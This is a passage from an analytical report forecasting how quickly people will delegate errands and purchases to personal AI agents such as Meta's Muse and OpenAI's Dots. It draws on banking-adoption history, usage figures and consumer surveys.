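None of these series covers the whole rise from 10% to 50%. Denmark had passed both marks before 2013, and Bulgaria passed 10% only in about 2019. But we can still measure the lag between countries. Trading Economics' *Individuals Using The Internet For Internet Banking* gives an EU average of 34% for 2010, so Bulgaria in 2024 was about 15 years behind the average. That is longer than the gap between pensioners and young adults in America.

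A person's country could matter more than their age. Euronews reported that four in five Danes over 65 banked online, compared with 55% of people aged 16 to 29 across the EU. More recent figures also show young Europeans behind an older group. In Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 69% of internet users aged 16 to 24 banked online in 2025, compared with 78% of those aged 25 to 64 and 61% of those aged 65 to 74.

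Adoption can also speed up after years of slow growth. In Cyprus, online banking use was lower in 2015 than in 2013, but it rose 24 points between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic. The German dip probably reflects a change in the survey rather than a quarter of the country's online bankers stopping and then starting again.

### Why people held back

The Federal Reserve asked phone owners with bank accounts why they did not use mobile banking, and let them give several reasons. In 2015, 88% said their banking needs were already met, 78% saw no reason to use mobile banking, and 73% worried about security. Fewer cited the small screen (43%), distrust of the technology (40%) or the lack of a smartphone (27%).

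When asked their main reason for starting, 39% of mobile banking users cited convenience, 26% getting a smartphone, and 19% their bank beginning to offer the service. Only 7% said they had become comfortable with its security. The two questions differ, and the most worried people may never have started. Still, security fears seem to have been common but not usually decisive. A company that makes its agent safer may therefore win fewer new users than it expects, unless it also makes the agent more useful.

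Among non-users whose bank offered mobile banking, 54% had no interest in any mobile banking activity even if the bank dealt with their concerns. But of the people who said in 2014 that they would probably not start using mobile banking within a year, 18% reported in 2015 that they had used it.

The evidence on trust is thinner for online banking. Fox and Beier cite a 2005 report by Consumer WebWatch, which found that people who had used a shopping or financial website trusted online banking more than those who had not. Using these sites may have built their trust, or more trusting people may have been more willing to use them. Fox warned in 2005 that phishing, in which criminals use fake emails to obtain bank details, was damaging customers' trust, but the share of adults who banked online later doubled.

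### Whether people looked at their money before moving it

In the 2015 survey, 94% of mobile banking users had checked a balance or recent transactions in the past year. Only 58% had moved money between their own accounts, 47% had paid a bill through their bank, and 16% had sent money to friends or relatives in the United States.

About 25% of phone owners with a bank account had used mobile banking to move money between accounts (58% of the 43% who used mobile banking). The share who used mobile banking for anything had reached 25% by about 2012, so moving money came roughly three or four years after the first use, which was mostly looking at accounts. Sending money to another person was further behind, at about 7% in 2015.

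The delay was shorter on computers. Fox and Beier report that 38% of internet users paid bills online in January 2005, little more than a year after online banking as a whole had reached that level. Some of those people may have paid on an electricity or phone company's website, so bill payment may not always have been a second step after banking online.

Neither estimate follows the same people over time. Some people had only one account and nothing to transfer, so they might never have gone beyond checking their balance, even if they weren't afraid to. The figures are consistent with people moving from low-risk to high-risk uses, but they don't prove that most people did.

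### A tool and a substitute

Online banking differs from delegation in who makes the decision. When the household with the $85 internet bill pays it through a bank's website, someone there chooses the payee, amount and date, and the bank's computer carries out those choices. If the amount is wrong, somebody probably mistyped it. An agent at the fourth delegation level can follow its instructions and still choose a contract the household would have refused.

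Mistakes are also easier to spot in banking. A customer who moves $200 from savings can see both balances change, and within weeks she knows whether the website works. The household can't judge its agent this way, because it never finds out what a better negotiator could have got from the provider. The law also limited bank customers' losses from unauthorised transfers.

Online banking is therefore better compared with the third level. Someone who approves a Dot's purchase is doing something close to what online bankers have done since the 1990s. A reasonable first guess is that use of approved payments will take about 12 years to climb from 10% to 50%, though eight is plausible if most new users already have a chatbot. The banking record is very little help in estimating how fast people will adopt payments without approval.

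### Automated investment advice and driverless cars

Automated investment advice is a closer precedent for the fourth level, because customers hand over judgement with money at stake. A customer of a robo-adviser answers questions about their goals and how much loss they can bear. The program then picks a mix of funds and trades them without the customer approving each trade.

Even so, a robo-adviser has much less freedom than a personal agent. It usually chooses from a short list of diversified funds by rules that an outsider could inspect, whereas an agent may have to deal with both landlords and airlines. Customers also find it hard to judge the advice from the results. If the market falls 12% and a cautious portfolio falls 8%, the adviser may have done its job well, but the customer sees only a loss. In a rising market, poor advice can look good. Customer growth would therefore be weak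 evidence that trust matched the quality of the advice.

Passengers in driverless cars hand over judgement more completely. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and 5% said they had ever ridden in a driverless car. When asked how comfortable they would be riding in one, 7% said extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, 28% not too comfortable and 43% not at all comfortable.

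The 5% reflects limited access as well as reluctance, since driverless taxis operated in only some American cities. The answers about comfort are more informative because people with no such taxi nearby can still say how they would feel. In the survey, 71% expected to feel uncomfortable. But a single survey can't show how fast that is changing, or whether people stop worrying after one ride.

A driverless car can kill its passenger, and most errors by an agent are far less serious. The survey is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to delegating a grocery order or a bill dispute, even though an agent's errors can be harder to notice. A passenger can watch the car brake for a cyclist and knows whether it arrived, but the household may not discover the cancellation fee for months. The survey is more relevant to changing the timing of a blood-pressure medicine, since most people would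 have a doctor or pharmacist they could ask instead.

The lag in adoption among older people may predict how people take up agents better than the adoption speeds do, at least for setting one up, because it appeared with both smartphones and online banking. The lag could be shorter this time because most Americans over 65 already own a smartphone, and Muse works inside an app that many people use to message their family. For tasks an agent does without approval, though, it could be longer, since an older person living on savings has less time to earn back a large loss.

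## How many people use personal agents now, and for what?

By late October 2026, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, or about 3% of adults there. A little under 1% of adults used it on a given day, most commonly for shopping. These are large numbers for a product six weeks old, but an earlier agent from OpenAI also attracted millions of people quickly, and most of them stopped using it within months.

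### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent to its subscribers in July 2025. It worked through a web browser and could, for example, build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, a technology news site, reported that its weekly users peaked at 4 million paying ChatGPT users around the time of the launch and fell to fewer than 1 million a few months later.

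OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that meant everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, about 680 million people at the time, usage peaked at 0.6%. If it meant only the 35 million who paid, usage started at 11% and then fell below 3%. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

If "a few months" means three, at least 37% of users left in an average month. In the version of the Bass model that allows for departures, a much slower loss of 30% a year was enough to hold use at about a quarter of its potential.

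The Information's source said people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some users did not know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. It also describes the name as confusing, because other parts of ChatGPT already worked like agents. These reasons are hard to separate, because someone who waits ten minutes for an agent that then fails to order groceries may well conclude that they don't know what it is for.

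OpenAI then turned to narrower products such as Shopping Research, which recommends things to buy. This was a step back to a lower level of delegation, from acting for users to advising them.

### Muse

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* that Muse had 5 million downloads by about 1 October. According to internal data described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people sent Muse at least one prompt each week, and more than 4 million used it in some way each week. Zuckerberg gave investors the figure of 10 million set-ups on 21 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

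The table shows these counts as shares of the roughly 300 million adults in the United States and Canada. The shares are slightly too high because the counts include some users who are minors or live elsewhere.

| Measure of Muse use | People | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a prompt in a week, early October | over 3 million | 1.0% |
| Used it in any way in a week, early October | over 4 million | 1.3% |
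| Had set it up by 21 October | over 10 million | 3.3% |
| Used it on a given day, October | about 2.5 million | 0.8% |
| Shopped with it | 0.6 to 2.5 million | 0.2–0.8% |

The range for shopping is wide because Zuckerberg said "more than a quarter of people who are using Muse" shop with it, and "people who are using Muse" could mean those who use it on a given day or everyone who has set it up.

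In early October, Muse therefore had about as many weekly users as ChatGPT Agent had at its peak. Muse then kept growing, whereas ChatGPT Agent lost users after its peak. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, put Muse's daily users at 2.5 million on 16 October, 15% more than a week earlier, according to Ammon News' *Meta's Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). This agrees with Meta's own figure of 25% of 10 million.

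About a million people a week used Muse without sending it a prompt. Some may have been reading a suggestion or looking at the results of an earlier request. The 3 million who sent prompts are probably a better measure of delegation, although many of those prompts will have been plain questions.

Setting up Muse must have been fairly easy. Sensor Tower estimated 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days, barely more than the number of set-ups Meta announced a few days later. Either almost everyone who downloaded the app set up an agent, or many people set one up without the app, for instance through WhatsApp. Meta may also count people who haven't connected an email account or a card, so the 3.3% is closer to the share who have tried Muse than to the share who use it regularly.

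### What Meta's figures leave out

The 25% who use Muse on a given day could be a different group each day, with everyone returning about every fourth day, or the same people every day, with the other 7.5 million having given up. Muse would be a very different product in each case, and a weekly count from late October would help show which is closer to the truth. The count from early October is less useful because it includes everyone who first tried Muse that week.

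Retention by cohort, the share of each week's new users who are still active later, would be an even better measure. Meta told investors that retention among Muse's earliest adopters seemed to improve the longer they used it, but gave no numbers. Sensor Tower estimates that Muse retained 30% of its US users after 7 days and 23% after 14, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for rival AI apps. Muse's lead shrank in the second week, when it lost almost a quarter of its remaining users and its rivals lost about a sixth.

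The spending figures have similar gaps. Zuckerberg put the average purchase at over $200, which is close to a day's pay for many Americans and so near the threshold for a consequential task. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than expected. Some people are evidently using Muse to buy more than groceries, but a few large purchases could be raising the average. For example, nine purchases of $50 and one flight for $1,600 average $205, and only the flight is consequential. The median purchase and the number of purchases per person would be more informative.

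Meta also did not tell investors how many purchases people returned, or how often Muse bought the wrong thing. A $900 television returned the next day raises the average as much as one the buyer keeps. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, so it has an interest in announcing gross sales.

These figures don't include whether people approved each purchase, which is the most serious omission for a forecast of delegation. A $200 coat adds the same amount to the average purchase size whether the buyer approved it on a screen or Muse bought it under a permission given in advance. From these figures, we can conclude only that the share of adults who let Muse spend without approval is no higher than the share who shop with it.

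### Why Muse grew and ChatGPT Agent shrank

The simplest difference is price. ChatGPT Agent was only for subscribers, which excluded about 95% of ChatGPT's weekly users, while Muse is free for most people. That explains why more people could try Muse, but not why 3 million people abandoned ChatGPT Agent. They were already paying for ChatGPT, so most of them could have used the agent again at no extra cost.

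Meta also promoted Muse heavily. It can advertise the agent across apps that 3.6 billion people use each day, and Sensor Tower estimates that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. EconoTimes cautions in *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) that these shares do not show how much Meta spent. OpenAI also had an enormous audience in 2025, yet some of its subscribers apparently never noticed its agent. Advertising, like price, mainly affects how many people try an agent.

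Capability better explains why people stay. AI models improved greatly in the 14 months between the two launches, and Meta said its newer model, Muse Wonder, raised quality, engagement and retention further. This is useful evidence because the product stayed free and kept the same name while the model changed. It would be stronger if Meta had published the figures and had not increased its advertising at around the same time.

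Knowing what to use an agent for probably matters too. Muse is at least as general as ChatGPT Agent, so generality alone did not make the earlier product fail, despite what OpenAI's move to narrower products implies. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that proactively helps people and suggests ideas, so users don't have to think of every task themselves. Shopping also gives them an obvious place to start.

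The two products differ in all four respects, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. It is also too early to call Muse a success, since ChatGPT Agent seemed to be doing well in its first weeks too.

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, may help answer this question. OpenAI first offered them to individuals on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. In November, it began testing them with some Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*). It released them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December. Plus subscribers in the United States can also use OpenAI's wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The lowest monthly price for individual access therefore fell by 80% in about nine weeks.

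There is no public count of Dots users to compare with Meta's. A count of people with access would be a poor substitute because, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are on by default for companies with an Enterprise plan, whether or not their employees want one. OpenAI's suggested uses include watching for an increase in an internet bill, looking for apartments, and noticing that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. In the last case, the Dot starts a refund request once the user approves.

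Like ChatGPT Agent, Dots are for OpenAI's paying subscribers, but they run on much better models and look for tasks themselves. If most Plus subscribers who try a Dot are still using it in spring 2027, capability and clarity were probably enough to keep them, and an agent can retain users without being free or having Meta's advertising. If most have stopped, the result will be harder to interpret, because Muse might have lost its users by then too.

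### Agent purchases in China

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, is well placed to offer agents to shoppers because it runs both the shops and an AI app, Qwen. It opened Qwen to other companies' agents in August. China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026) describes one from the courier SF Express that arranges a delivery using a saved address, and another that suggests investments based on the user's portfolio. In October, Alibaba was preparing a personal agent called Qwen Go. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) lists claiming shopping refunds and compensation for delayed flights among its tasks.

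Claims and refunds may be an easy first step toward delegating consequential tasks. If an agent fails to get $100 for a late flight, most passengers are no worse off than if they had not claimed. But Alibaba's announcements are only evidence of what the company expects people to delegate. Without counts of completed purchases, returns and repeat users, they can't show whether Chinese consumers are ahead of American ones in using agents.

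### Agents for work

OpenAI's work agents have grown faster than its consumer ones. Codex, which it built for programmers, had 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and about 8 million by mid-July. ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July, carries out longer office tasks across a person's apps and files. Within two weeks of its release, the two products together passed 10 million weekly users, paying or not, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Some of the growth came from a new model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage use.

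More than a million people were using Codex for work other than software. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, found that the number of weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January and June, and grew faster among non-developers. Those non-developers edited documents, analysed spreadsheets and coordinated communication, and some used Codex for hobbies or their own finances.

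Use of Codex depended heavily on where people worked. Over 28 days, fewer than 1% of active users with individual accounts used it, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation and almost everyone at OpenAI, although all three groups were offered the same product. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from access to relevant files, managers' expectations, skills and ways of reviewing the work. Households have few of these. For example, nobody at home has the job of checking what an agent agreed with the internet provider.

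People also gave Codex bigger tasks. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. But the size of a task is a poor measure of its stakes, because a bad payment takes only seconds to make and a day's work on a spreadsheet may be harmless if someone checks it. Not every use of Codex involves delegation, either. In one week in June, about 60% of exchanges with Codex used an outside tool, compared with 22% for ChatGPT.

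### Tools that can act and move money

The figures for the products above show how many people use them but very little about what the agents can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied this by counting the tools that developers publish for agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from November 2024 to February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, and are published in packages called servers.

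An AI model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. About 36% of the tools could change something. These tools were much more popular than the rest, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

Most of this has little to do with personal errands. Servers for software and IT accounted for 90% of downloads, but computing and mathematical work made up about 30% of queries to the browser agent from the AI company Perplexity. Stein also found that most tools for taking action supported work in medium-stakes occupations, such as running computer systems. Medical tools could process images but usually could not authorise prescriptions.

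Finance was an exception because it had more tools for action than expected given the stakes of its occupations. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of all the servers in the study. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the 36-fold growth in the total number of tools over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* points to a concentration in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

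A download also does not show that an agent ever used the tool, let alone that it spent anything. The study had download figures for only a fifth of the servers, and it left out the ready-made connections that people add inside a chatbot, which are closer to what Muse and Dots users have. For a forecast, the study is useful as an early signal of what consumer agents will be able to do. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, and Stein notes that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built one into its chatbot four months later. OpenAI followed four months after that. Payments took longer. Developers had published dozens of payment servers by January 2025, but Dots did not get a wallet until November 2026.

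## What do people say they would hand over, and does it predict what they do?

In three surveys from 2026, roughly one person in ten said they would let an agent buy things without approval. Many more said they would hand over an errand, or a purchase they could approve first. These answers help forecasters, but people often don't do what they say they will, and some who say no later change their minds. Nobody has yet followed the same people long enough to know how often either happens with agents.

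### Errands, negotiations and purchases

On 7 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable with a shopping agent spending "without your final approval". Of those asked, 56% would not let an agent shop for them at all, 24% would want to approve every purchase, and 10% would let it spend more than $25. The question is better than most because it specifies both the amount and who approves.

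Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, asked 1,442 Australian adults in October which of ten tasks they would let an agent do without checking with them first. Laguilles (2026) reports in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* that 25% would let it add items to a shopping list and 17% would let it reserve a restaurant table. Only 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase. Half would allow none of the ten. When asked whether they would consider using a personal agent at all, 26% said yes and 51% said no. Of 1,385 Americans who answered the same questions, 32% would consider an agent and 40% would allow none of the tasks.

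19% of the Australians would let an agent negotiate a lower bill unchecked, almost three times the share who would let it buy something. This is odd because a negotiation can also commit the user to spending money. The dispute over the $85 internet bill, for example, ended in a contract worth $1,560. Respondents may have imagined the agent getting a lower price without a new contract.

The same may be true of a YouGov survey of 1,126 US adult citizens from 26–29 June. In it, 28% said they definitely or probably would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, and just as many would let it answer their calls and messages. Among people who used AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate, compared with 8% of people who never used it.

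Channel V Media, a public relations agency in New York, commissioned a much larger survey of 7,675 US adults, also in June. Rijo (2026) reports in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* that 40% would let an agent do at least one everyday task, 8% already used agents, and 18% thought agents were a good idea. The most popular task was booking a restaurant, at 12%, followed by buying groceries, at 11%. Only 5% would let an agent buy a car. Channel V Media did not disclose the exact wording of the questions, the number of tasks listed or the definition of an agent that respondents saw.

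In a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture, people were less willing to delegate when the agent had more freedom to decide. Accenture's *Talk to my AI agent* (2026) reports that 74% said they would delegate routine tasks such as negotiating a deal or resolving a complaint, provided the agent acted strictly on instruction. Only 32% would let it decide what to buy, even if they made the payment themselves, and 9% would let it choose and pay. Chain Store Age's *Accenture* dates the survey to 7–22 January and adds that the 32% wanted limits on matters such as price.

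Accenture also found that 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. That is compatible with the 9%, because few people let even their best friend shop for them unsupervised. The 32% is harder to reconcile with Accenture's finding that only 12% are open to agents making purchase decisions.

### Why the headline figures differ so much

The way a company adds up its answers can also change the result greatly. Channel V Media's 40% counts everyone who picked anything from the list, although no more than about one person in eight picked any single task. A longer list would have raised the total even if no one were more willing to delegate. Accenture also reports a total of this kind, with 80% saying they would consider delegating at least one daily activity once protections were in place.

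Definitions of "agent" also vary. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention software, in which 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. Channel V Media's figure for agent use was 8%. SEON's figure can't refer to agents like Muse or Dots, because only 48% of Americans in YouGov's April survey used AI of any kind every week. Many of SEON's respondents had probably just asked a chatbot a question.

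Reports of past behaviour have the same problem. In a multi-country survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026), 10% of people said they had used AI agents to buy products, and 11% said they let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases. Someone with a monthly cat food subscription could truthfully have said yes to the second question.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In YouGov's June survey, 25% said they would definitely or probably let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they got a mortgage or loan. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a university survey of 5,154 US adults in July, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final call on loans unsupervised. The Rutgers respondents could say that AI should assist without making the final decision, and many people who would otherwise give a cautious yes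 probably prefer that option. Neither question is about an agent that works for the borrower, but a survey about agents could easily produce the same difference.

Most of these surveys also recruit from people who have signed up to answer questions online. Researchers can weight the results to match the population on age, education and other traits, but people who join online panels may still be more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education. Some surveys sample a narrower group. For example, Visa's 2025 survey on AI shopping recruited only adults aged 18 to 65 who shopped online every month and held a payment card, and showed them a video of an AI assistant helping people shop. These respondents were probably unusually receptive to AI shopping.

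Survey sponsors often have something to sell. Channel V Media helps companies influence how AI systems describe them, and Accenture advises brands on winning over agents, so both benefit if clients think consumers are about to delegate their shopping. The software company Adobe reports that 83% of consumers would trust a specialised agent with specific financial tasks without human oversight, but those tasks could include minor ones such as sorting receipts. In another Adobe survey, only 21% were comfortable with an agent making a final decision about a product or service, and 16% with one handling a large and complex purchase from research to final decision.

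A sponsor's commercial interest can also favor findings of reluctance. The marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI making purchases on their behalf (MediaPost, *Study*, 2026). Signicat, which sells identity checks, found that 69% of consumers were uncomfortable with it (Gibson, *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf*, 2026). Both figures could be accurate, since a person can be open to something that makes them uncomfortable. Knowing a sponsor's interest is more useful for understanding which question it asked and which result it put in the headline than for judging whether the figure is wrong.

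### Willingness across 45 everyday tasks

Wheeler and colleagues had no product to sell and asked the same questions about every task. They recruited 289 US adults between April and July 2026, first through their own contacts and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person considered nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the task "completely". They answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

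| Area | Average answer, 0–4 | Chose "the entire amount" |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Learning (2.26), household tasks (2.09) and creative work (1.93) fell in between. Personal finance divided people more than its average suggests. It had the third-highest share who wanted the AI to do everything, but also the second-highest share who wanted it to do nothing (18.7%, after mental health at 31.8%).

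These answers are higher than those in the commercial surveys, partly because the question assumes an AI that can do the whole task. The question measures what people would want from a competent agent, so somebody who answered 4 might still refuse to use today's agents. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI, with 54% using a chatbot or similar tool at least daily.

The question also left out approval. Wheeler and colleagues based their finding that people often wanted to keep the final say on a separate question about how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of usable answers to that question explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. Other respondents may have taken this for granted, so the share who want an approval step could be much larger.

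Wheeler and colleagues then used a regression to find which factors predicted the answers when the others were held constant, accounting for each person having answered about several tasks. Trust in the agent had the strongest association. People who rated their trust one point higher, on a five-point scale, wanted 0.47 points more automation. Answers were also 0.20 points higher for each extra point of wanting the AI to take the lead, 0.16 higher among people who had already used AI for that task, and 0.07 higher for each extra point of expected savings. They were 0.08 points lower for each extra point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling.

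With trust held constant, privacy concern made almost no difference. The answer rose by an estimated 0.003 points for each additional point of concern (95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). Even at the low end of that interval, moving from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned" would lower the answer by only about 0.14 points. But privacy concern could still matter by reducing trust, and the estimate leaves out that effect. For example, someone who expects Meta to misuse their email may trust Muse less.

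More surprisingly, people did not want less automation of tasks they thought affected their own long-term well-being or identity, when the model held the other factors constant. The model also adjusted for the area of life, which may have hidden some of the effect of high stakes. Still, the result suggests that people who trust an agent may not become much more cautious when a mistake would hurt them more.

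### Turning answers into a forecast

For more than 60 years, marketing researchers have compared what people say they will buy with what they actually buy. Morwitz, in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, concludes from this research that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. Intentions can still improve a forecast. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that combining forecasting methods, including ones based on intentions, gave errors about a third lower than extrapolating past sales. People knew those products well, so their intentions about agents will probably be less accurate.

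Many of the people who eventually buy something had said they would not. Even if few of the people who say no change their minds, they can account for most purchases because they far outnumber the people who say yes. Someone with a 10% chance of buying and someone with no chance would both answer no to a yes-or-no question, so in the 1960s researchers began asking for a probability, on a scale from 0 (no chance) to 10 (certain). In a comparison using car purchases, these probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in purchase rates as stated intentions did. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) also recommends asking for probabilities, and using a scale to convert stated intentions into true ones.

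A conversion assigns each answer a probability that the person will do what they said. Suppose the 28% who say they would let AI negotiate a major purchase consist of 8% who definitely would and 20% who probably would. Both this split and the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Answer | Share of adults | Chance of doing it within a year | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely would | 8% | 30% | 2.4 points |
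| Probably would | 20% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| Probably would not | 30% | 3% | 0.9 points |
| Definitely would not, or unsure | 42% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| All adults | 100% | | 5.7% |

The chances are low even in the first row because many willing people will not make a major purchase that year or will not have an agent. The forecast is about a fifth of the headline figure.

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. In the Federal Reserve's surveys of mobile banking, 18% of people who said they would probably not start within a year had used it by the next survey. If the same rate applied to agents, the forecast would rise to 10.2%, and more than half of the people delegating would be people who had said no or been unsure. That rate is probably much too high for agents, because mobile banking was already common by then, but no equivalent rate has been measured for agents.

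Asking people about their intentions can also change what they do. MarketingProfs describes a method that accounts for this by comparing surveyed customers with similar unsurveyed ones. In three large field studies, covering a French online grocer, cars and personal computers, intentions predicted behaviour less well than researchers had thought. A company that surveys its users and then tracks what they buy could therefore overestimate how well the same answers would predict the behaviour of people it didn't survey.

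### What people delegate in practice

Experiments avoid some of these problems by recording what people do. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students carried out 16 tasks on a website, such as editing a profile or deleting a user. One group could choose between clicking through the site and asking an AI assistant, another was told to use the assistant as much as possible, and a third had no assistant. Students with an assistant did not systematically avoid delegating riskier operations such as deletion. About half of the variation in how much they used it came from differences between students.

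This is weak evidence about consequential tasks because the students had nothing to lose if the assistant deleted the wrong user, and the researchers had told them it could do the tasks. The differences between people may carry over better to consequential tasks. If they do, the first people to let an agent make large payments will mostly be those who already delegate a lot of errands, and survey questions about what people delegate now may predict more than questions about how they feel about payments.

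It would also be useful to ask people how often they expect an agent to succeed. In the simulations in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated far more often when they were confident the AI would get the answer right. Knowing more about AI had no reliable effect on how often they delegated.

Purchases made outside the laboratory do not necessarily contradict the surveys. In April, only 10% of Americans told YouGov they would let an agent spend more than $25 without approval. Six months later, Muse's average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). But the people who shop with Muse chose to install it, and all its users, including those who don't shop with it, make up only about 3% of adults in the United States and Canada. Even if every Muse shopper had spent $200 without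 approval, they could all have come from the 10% who were already willing.

Many of them probably approved their purchases, and if so, the 10% is the wrong comparison. The 24% who wanted to approve every transaction could also be shopping with Muse as they said they would.

A third possibility is that using AI makes people more willing to delegate. In YouGov's April survey, 22% of people who had used AI to find recipes said they would let an agent spend more than $25 without approval, compared with 10% of all respondents. Wheeler and colleagues found a similar association with past use. But people who ask AI for recipes may have been more willing from the start, and neither survey followed anyone over time. Muse does not seem to have changed many minds among the wider public yet. A month after its launch, 40% of Americans still rejected all ten of Conjointly's tasks, though most of them had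 probably never tried Muse.

Self-selection alone can explain the figures so far. It no longer could if, for example, 15% of adults let agents spend more than $25 without approval, because some of them would have to have changed their minds. Meta could find out sooner whether using Muse changes people's minds by asking new users what they would let it do, both when they sign up and three months later, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who had not signed up.

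## Which groups delegate first, and do the gaps close?

People in their thirties and early forties will probably be the first large group to let agents spend their money, even though adults under 30 are slightly more likely to use chatbots. Men seem readier than women to give an agent a large budget. The gender gap in chatbot use almost disappeared between 2024 and 2026, but the gap between the youngest and oldest American adults stayed at 43 percentage points.

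### Age

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts chatbot use in February at 66% among US adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 or over. The table also includes figures from Conjointly's survey of Australians, which Laguilles reported, and SEON's survey of Americans, which Bacudo reported.

| Measure | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot (US) | 66% | 61% | 23% |
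| Use a chatbot daily (US) | 31% | 34% | 7% |
| Would consider a personal agent (Australia) | 38% | 34% | 12% |
| Would share financial information with an agent (US) | 22% | 23% | 4% |
| Uncomfortable with an agent using their card (US) | 47% | 34% | 65% |

The three sources use different age bands. "Middle" means 30 to 49 for Pew, 30 to 55 for Conjointly, and Millennials, now about 30 to 45, for SEON. "Oldest" means 65 or over for Pew, over 55 for Conjointly, and Boomers, now in their sixties and seventies, for SEON.

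The youngest and middle groups are similar on most of these measures. The exception is payment by card, where Gen Z (adults under 30) were 13 points more likely than Millennials to be uncomfortable. SEON asked about a purchase the person had requested, so the question was about handing over card details rather than letting the agent choose what to buy.

Income could explain this. An agent that wastes $200 is a much bigger problem for a 23-year-old with $300 in the bank than for a 40-year-old with $5,000. Some young adults also have no credit card and may have been answering about a situation they had never faced.

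Family workload may matter too. If an agent takes two hours to set up and saves 15 minutes per errand, it needs eight errands to make up the setup time. A single person who gives it two errands a month would need four months, while a parent who gives it ten would need less than one. Pew found that 15% of people aged 30 to 49 had a robot vacuum, compared with 9% of those under 30. The older group may be more willing to hand over chores, or more of them may just have a house to clean.

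Income and cards seem to explain Gen Z's wariness of payments better than pessimism about AI does. Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 37% of those under 30 expected it to affect them badly over the next 20 years, compared with 30% of those aged 30 to 49. But if pessimism were the cause, Gen Z should also be less willing to share financial information, and they are not. Their wariness seems to be specific to spending.

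PYMNTS's *Gen X Keeps the Wallet* reports a large gap between using AI and letting it buy things in the next generation up as well. Nearly six in ten members of Gen X, now roughly 46 to 61, use AI for personal tasks, but only 23% want an agent to shop and buy for them.

### Gender

In August 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to say they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, the gap was three points (50% against 47%), according to the full *Americans and AI 2026* report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Men were still more likely to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%) and to be extremely or very confident in using them (22% against 15%).

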